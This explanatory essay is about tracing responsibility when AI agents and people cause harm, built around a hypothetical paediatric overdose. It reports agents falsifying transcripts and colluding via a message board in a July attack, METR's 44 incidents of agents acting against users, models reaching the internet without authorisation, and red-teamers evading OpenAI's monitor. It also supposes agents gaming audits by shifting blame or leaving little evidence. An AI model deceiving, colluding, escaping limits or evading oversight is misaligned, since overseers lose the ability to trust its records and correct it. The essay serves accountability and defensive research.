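Some organisations let an agent log in with an employee's username and password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told the US standards agency NIST that the agent's actions then look exactly like the employee's in every audit log. Its members have seen private equity firms do this with assistants that read email and shared documents. If an agent at the hospital used the pharmacist's login, the log would list the pharmacist as having approved the overdose, even if the pharmacist never saw the order.

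NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Deciding what counts as the same agent is harder. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether an identity should be fixed or last for only one task. With a one-task identity, it would be hard to discover that the same planning agent had dropped units at three other hospitals. A fixed identity could stay the same while the model and its instructions changed, so the agent might behave quite differently from the version that passed its tests. Recording a permanent identifier for the product, a temporary one for the run, and the versions of the model and instructions would avoid both problems.

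An agent's identity doesn't show what it was allowed to do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a framework in which people formally delegate authority to an agent and limit its permissions. In the overdose case, this could show whether the hospital had let the planning agent pass prescriptions to another company's software. *Auditable Agents* points out that such a framework covers authorisation but not everything the agents do afterwards.

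### A record at every handoff

To find where the unit disappeared, an investigator has to see what each party received as well as what it sent. A useful record of a handoff would contain:

- the sender and receiver, with their versions
- the exact content that left one and reached the other
- the instructions and permissions that came with it
- whether the receiver accepted, questioned or refused the task
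- the time, and the earlier handoff that led to this one

A log that mentions every action can still be nearly useless if it omits the necessary details. *Auditable Agents* therefore measures separately how many relevant actions appear in the record and how many of the necessary details survive for each. It also proves that if a rule depends on a detail that no entry contains, nobody can determine from the record whether anyone broke the rule. Suppose the hospital requires every weight to have a unit, but its log stores weights in a column that accepts only numbers. An entry of "44" would not show whether the planning agent left out the unit or the log discarded it.

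The investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the record. The paper distinguishes four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry breaks every later link. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders check the record without trusting the company that kept it.

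The safest record of a handoff between two agents is one that neither agent writes. A signature does not make an entry true, since an agent that falsely reports checking a unit can sign the false report. Signing a log after an accident also cannot show that the log was intact beforehand. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, notes that agents falsified parts of some transcripts from the July attack. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect the tools that record agents as security-critical infrastructure.

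### Scoring a ten-action trace

*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how well a record preserves responsibility. Each relevant action has a chain that runs from whoever carried it out back to the principal. An investigator follows the chain from the executor and stops at the first party the record does not identify. Then

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions,

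attribution chain depth = sum of the recovered chain lengths / all relevant actions.

Suppose the overdose trace contains ten relevant actions, and the hospital is the principal in each case.

| Actions | True chain | Parties recovered per action |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by the planning agent | Planning agent, hospital | 2 of 2 |
| 1 by the dosing agent | Dosing agent, planning agent, hospital | 3 of 3 |
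| 2 more by the dosing agent | Dosing agent, planning agent, hospital | 1 of 3 |
| 2 by the dosing agent's calculator | Calculator, dosing agent, planning agent, hospital | 2 of 4 |
| 1 approval under a shared login | Pharmacist, hospital | 0 of 2 |

Five chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 5/10, or 50 per cent. Attribution chain depth is

(4 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 1.7.

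The true chains average 2.7 parties and the recorded chains average 1.7, so the record loses an average of one party per action. A recorded depth of 1.7 means little without the true length, because it would be almost perfect in a system with very short chains and poor in one with long chains.

The overall score of 50 per cent also makes the record look better than it is. Four of the five complete chains belong to the planning agent, which the hospital can identify easily. A dispute between the two companies would mostly be about the five actions by the dosing agent and its calculator, and only one of these has a complete chain. A hospital should therefore ask for the score at each company boundary as well as the overall score.

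An organisation cannot calculate either measure from an incomplete record, because both require the true chains of who called whom. It can calculate them in a test where it knows those chains, but after a real accident it may not know what is missing from the record.

*Auditable Agents* reports neither measure for a deployed system, and acknowledges that it does not include a complete audit of one. Its closest evidence comes from Aegis, a program that some of the same researchers built to check each tool call before it runs and write a signed record. Aegis identified the immediate executor but only part of the chain behind it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion by analysis. It lists six kinds of evidence a decision record should contain, and judges that a system of fixed rules can supply five by design but a system of AI agents cannot fully supply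 any. This is one researcher's assessment of types of system, not yet supported by measurements of working products.

If the logs are gone, the text may retain some evidence. *Auditable Agents* also reports tests of a method that gives each agent's writing a hidden statistical pattern, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of word fragments to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods. Neither result would justify accusing anyone.

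### Why a chain can miss the point

Every agent in the July attack had a short chain, in which OpenAI launched the agent and the agent acted. A log could record all of those chains and score 100 per cent for completeness, yet omit the message board through which the agents influenced one another.

For joint behaviour of this kind, *Auditable Agents* replaces the chain with a network. An arrow from one party to another means the first party's output influenced the second's actions. In the overdose case, arrows run from the child's record to the planning agent, from the planning agent to the dosing agent, and from the finished order to the pharmacist. Another arrow runs to the pharmacist from years of needless flags on other patients' orders. Those flags are outside this child's trace, so even a perfect log of the order would not show their influence.

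Networks of influence among agents are much harder to recover. With 1,200 agents, there are about 1.4 million possible links from one agent to another. A log can record that an agent read a message, but not whether the message changed its behaviour. An investigator can use the log to find messages that may have mattered, but would have to remove messages and rerun the agents to learn which ones did.

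### What is advised and what is required

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is the main American effort. The agency's February 2026 concept paper consists mostly of questions, and Pillsbury, a law firm, describes listening sessions for the finance, health care and education sectors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine how to trace an action to an agent and to the person who delegated the task. NIST intends to adapt existing login standards rather than invent new ones. By late October the agency had got as far as a set of design principles, which Booth (2026) presented on its blog in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

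Companies also need a common format to join their logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is writing one. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines how to record calls to agents, and the project labels it as still in development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. Common names for agent steps and tool calls would help an investigator compare two companies' records, but would not make either company record the unit of a weight.

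The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is at an earlier stage. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session at the task force's recent San Francisco meeting on tracing delegation between agents.

Governments have offered broader advice. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents is voluntary. The August 2026 framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government sorts systems by how much common governance the agents share, and identifies who can apply each control:

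- **Singular governance:** one organisation runs every agent, so it can simply order a complete log.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, so they have to negotiate what each will record.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, so no single organisation can impose a common record.

The overdose case falls into the second group if the hospital connected the two agents under a contract. It may fall into the third if the planning agent found the dosing agent on its own. The framework helps people recognise this difference before an accident, although by design it makes no policy recommendations.

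None of these documents obliges a hospital or developer to keep records. The presumption of a defect in the European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a reason to keep them, but the directive does not specify what a handoff record must contain. Until some law does, a hospital's best option is to require such records in its contracts. It could refuse to connect any agent whose developer will not record the content of each handoff.

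### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Writing the record takes very little time. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. False alarms could be a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly stopped or questioned 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a hospital whose agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day would have 120 needless interruptions. If each one went to a pharmacist, the system would add to the problem that made the pharmacist ignore flags.

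Searching the records is a larger task. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of the incidents, in January, was not discovered until August. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* describes a less demanding arrangement that keeps full records of some decisions and brief records of the rest. But if the hospital kept full records of a random one in 20 orders, there would be a 95 per cent chance that it had no full record of this child's order. Keeping full records of every high-risk order for a limited time makes more sense than random sampling.

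Privacy is a more serious objection. Flanagan asks how identifying an agent affects the person it acts for. An identifier tied to one person and visible to every service the agent visits could let companies track that person across the internet. In the hospital, a full handoff record would put the child's weight and prescriptions in the files of two software companies. *Auditable Agents* accepts that detailed records can conflict with data protection rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible. It suggests several remedies but does not establish which preserve enough detail for an audit.

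Developers also have trade secrets, such as the instructions they give their agents. One compromise would let each company keep the contents of its records private and share only fingerprints of them. In a dispute, a court could order a company to produce the contents and check them against the fingerprints. The companies would have to mix a random value into each fingerprint. Otherwise, because there are so few plausible weights, anyone could compute a fingerprint for each and find the match. The scheme would also fail if a company lost its files. *Auditable Agents* lists as an open problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict from partial records without any of them seeing everything.

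### Testing whether the overseer can catch errors

Even a perfect record of the pharmacist's approval would be weak evidence of whether the pharmacist could have prevented the overdose. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* acknowledges that trace data cannot distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one. The hospital can tell them apart with a planted-error test, in which it mixes orders with known errors into the pharmacist's normal work, counts how many the pharmacist stops, and intercepts the rest before they reach a patient. Airports test security staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

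Suppose the pharmacist catches 6 of 40 planted errors, a rate of 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 29 per cent. If 100 dangerous orders reached this pharmacist, about 85 would get through, and about 71 would get through even at the top of the interval. This small sample is enough to show that the hospital shouldn't name this person as its safeguard. A larger test would mainly be useful for measuring improvement. With 30 catches out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 11 and 21 per cent.

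The hospital must also count how often the pharmacist rejects correct orders. Someone who rejected 15 per cent of orders at random, without reading them, would catch 15 per cent of the errors on average. Flagged and unflagged errors should be scored separately because they test different things. If there were 20 of each and all six errors the pharmacist caught were flagged, the pharmacist would have caught 30 per cent of the flagged errors and none of the unflagged ones. The true catch rate for unflagged errors could still be as high as about 16 per cent. The order in the overdose case had no flag, so the rate for unflagged errors is the relevant one.

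A low score does not establish that the pharmacist is to blame. The hospital should give the same orders to other competent pharmacists under the same conditions, and then to some who have more time, fewer needless flags and a screen that shows the original weight. If everyone catches about 15 per cent of the errors under normal conditions and 80 per cent under better ones, the conditions are the main problem, and the people who set them could have prevented most of the errors. If the others catch 80 per cent under normal conditions, the case against this pharmacist is much stronger.

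Before the test, managers might sincerely believe that the approval step worked. If they still name the pharmacist as the safeguard after seeing a 15 per cent catch rate, ignorance no longer excuses them. A hospital that fears liability therefore has a reason not to run the test, so a regulator or insurer may have to ask for it.

If planted errors are too frequent or too obvious, the test can overstate how well people catch real ones, because people look harder when they expect to find something. The test should use realistic errors, spread thinly over ordinary work. Staff should know beforehand that the programme exists and whether managers can use the results to discipline them, but not which orders are part of it.

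Software that monitors agents needs testing too. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Such exercises show that a monitor can be evaded, but estimating how often it would catch ordinary misbehaviour requires a fixed set of planted cases.

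### A test with people and agents in the same team

Records, reruns and planted errors each provide part of the answer, and an investigator would want to know how well they work together. The failure-attribution collections are a poor guide to this because they include almost no people. *Auditable Agents* mentions two related tests. CatchBench compares how well failures can be detected from evidence available before, during and after a run, and WeClawArena records what happens when agents that serve different users work together. Neither is designed to determine how a pharmacist, a hospital manager and two developers should share responsibility.

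A more suitable test could simulate a hospital pharmacy, with real pharmacists and agents from several developers. The organisers would plant known faults, including some that no agent committed:

- **An action:** the planning agent drops a unit.
- **An instruction:** the hospital tells the dosing agent to flag only extreme doses.
- **A design choice:** the message format has no field for units.
- **A working condition:** the approval screen hides the patient's weight.

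Some runs should contain two faults that matter only in combination, like the missing flag and the pharmacist's habit. Others should contain a harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented, to test whether a method correctly assigns no blame.

A pharmacist cannot repeat a case as if seeing it for the first time, so the organisers would randomly assign new teams to each combination of faults. Three faults, each present or absent, produce eight combinations, so assigning 30 teams to each would require 240 teams. If half the teams with one combination caused an overdose, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overdose rate would run from about 33 to 67 per cent. The experiment would be expensive and could detect large effects but not small ones.

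Investigators, human or AI, would then receive the records without the answer key. Their conclusions would get three separate scores.

One test should measure whether an investigator can find a planted fault and identify who introduced it. If the message format had no field for units, an investigator who blamed the planning agent would score low, because the engineer who designed the format made the error almost certain. Evaluators should compare the investigator's score with the scores of simple rules, such as always blaming the last party to act.

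**Stability.** Different judges and methods should reach the same conclusion from the same record, and changing the parties' names or the order of the documents should not affect it. Raw agreement can be misleading because judges who usually blame the same party will often agree by chance. Suppose two judges each blame the pharmacist in 80 of 100 runs and an agent in the other 20. They would agree in about 68 runs by chance alone, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree in 80, that is 12 runs above chance out of a possible 32, or 38 per cent. Their agreement may reflect a shared prejudice against pharmacists more than a shared understanding of the cases.

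To test whether blame follows control, the organisers would keep the outcome the same and vary the pharmacist's ability to prevent it. Suppose competent pharmacists stop 10 per cent of the bad orders when the screen hides the patient's weight and 90 per cent when it shows "44 pounds". An investigator who assigns the pharmacist half the blame in both versions is ignoring control. The test would also supply the evidence that research on moral crumple zones lacks.

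### What could go wrong with such a test

Planted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones, as they were in the collections of altered traces, so one team should plant the faults and another should check whether a simple program can spot them from the wording alone. The organisers should also include some natural failures, even though their correct answers will be less certain.

Writing the answer key requires moral choices, such as whether the dosing agent should have flagged a weight without a unit, refused it or assumed kilograms. The organisers should publish the duties they assume in advance and score the same conclusions under more than one set of duties. An investigator could then do well under one set and badly under another, which would at least make disagreement about the duties visible.

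Developers might also train their agents to do well on the test, which could teach the agents to shift blame. For example, a dosing agent could add "please verify the patient's weight" to every order. The records would then make the pharmacist look responsible for any error, even though people soon stop reading a warning that appears on every order. The organisers could detect this by removing the sentence for half of the teams. If the pharmacists catch no more errors with the sentence than without it, it protects only the developer. An agent could also ask for approval at every step, or write so little that investigators have no evidence against it. Scores should therefore depend on the harm and on what each party could have prevented, never on how much blame an agent avoids. The organisers should also keep some of the attribution methods secret from developers.

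Volunteers in a simulated pharmacy know that no child will be hurt and that nobody will lose a licence. They may catch errors at a different rate than staff in a real hospital, so a hospital would still have to run its own tests with planted errors.

### The access investigators would need

Tests cannot replace investigations of real incidents. On 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first visited OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misbehaving AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst ones. A METR report in May had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

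Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the company's planned remedy addresses it. This would require much more access than OpenAI granted in August.

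| What METR's proposal calls for | What investigators of the July attack had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts by the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Some information from OpenAI's researchers |
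| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | An agreed scope that excluded training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These could show how much OpenAI's accidental rewards for cheating contributed to the attack. Running them on a large model would be expensive, and a smaller model might not behave the same way.

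Running the original model should be easier, provided the company keeps it. Wijk and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model after the incident. OpenAI did not say it had deleted the model, so a later investigator might still be able to use it. If a rule required companies to preserve the models, instructions and logs involved in a serious incident, complying would take little work compared with trying to recreate them.

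METR mostly asks why the models behaved as they did. To decide whether anyone deserves blame, investigators would also have to ask the staff who saw the warnings in June and July what they understood and why they let the tests continue. Staff may be reluctant to answer if their employer can end the investigation or edit the report.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists like METR. *AI Incident Response*, the slides for a NIST workshop, proposes something more modest: recommendations on how to respond when AI malfunctions or people misuse it. These would not give anyone a right to enter a company. For the overdose, a body with power only over AI developers would not be enough. It could obtain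 the two agents' logs, but the records of ignored flags, and the managers who knew about them, are at the hospital.
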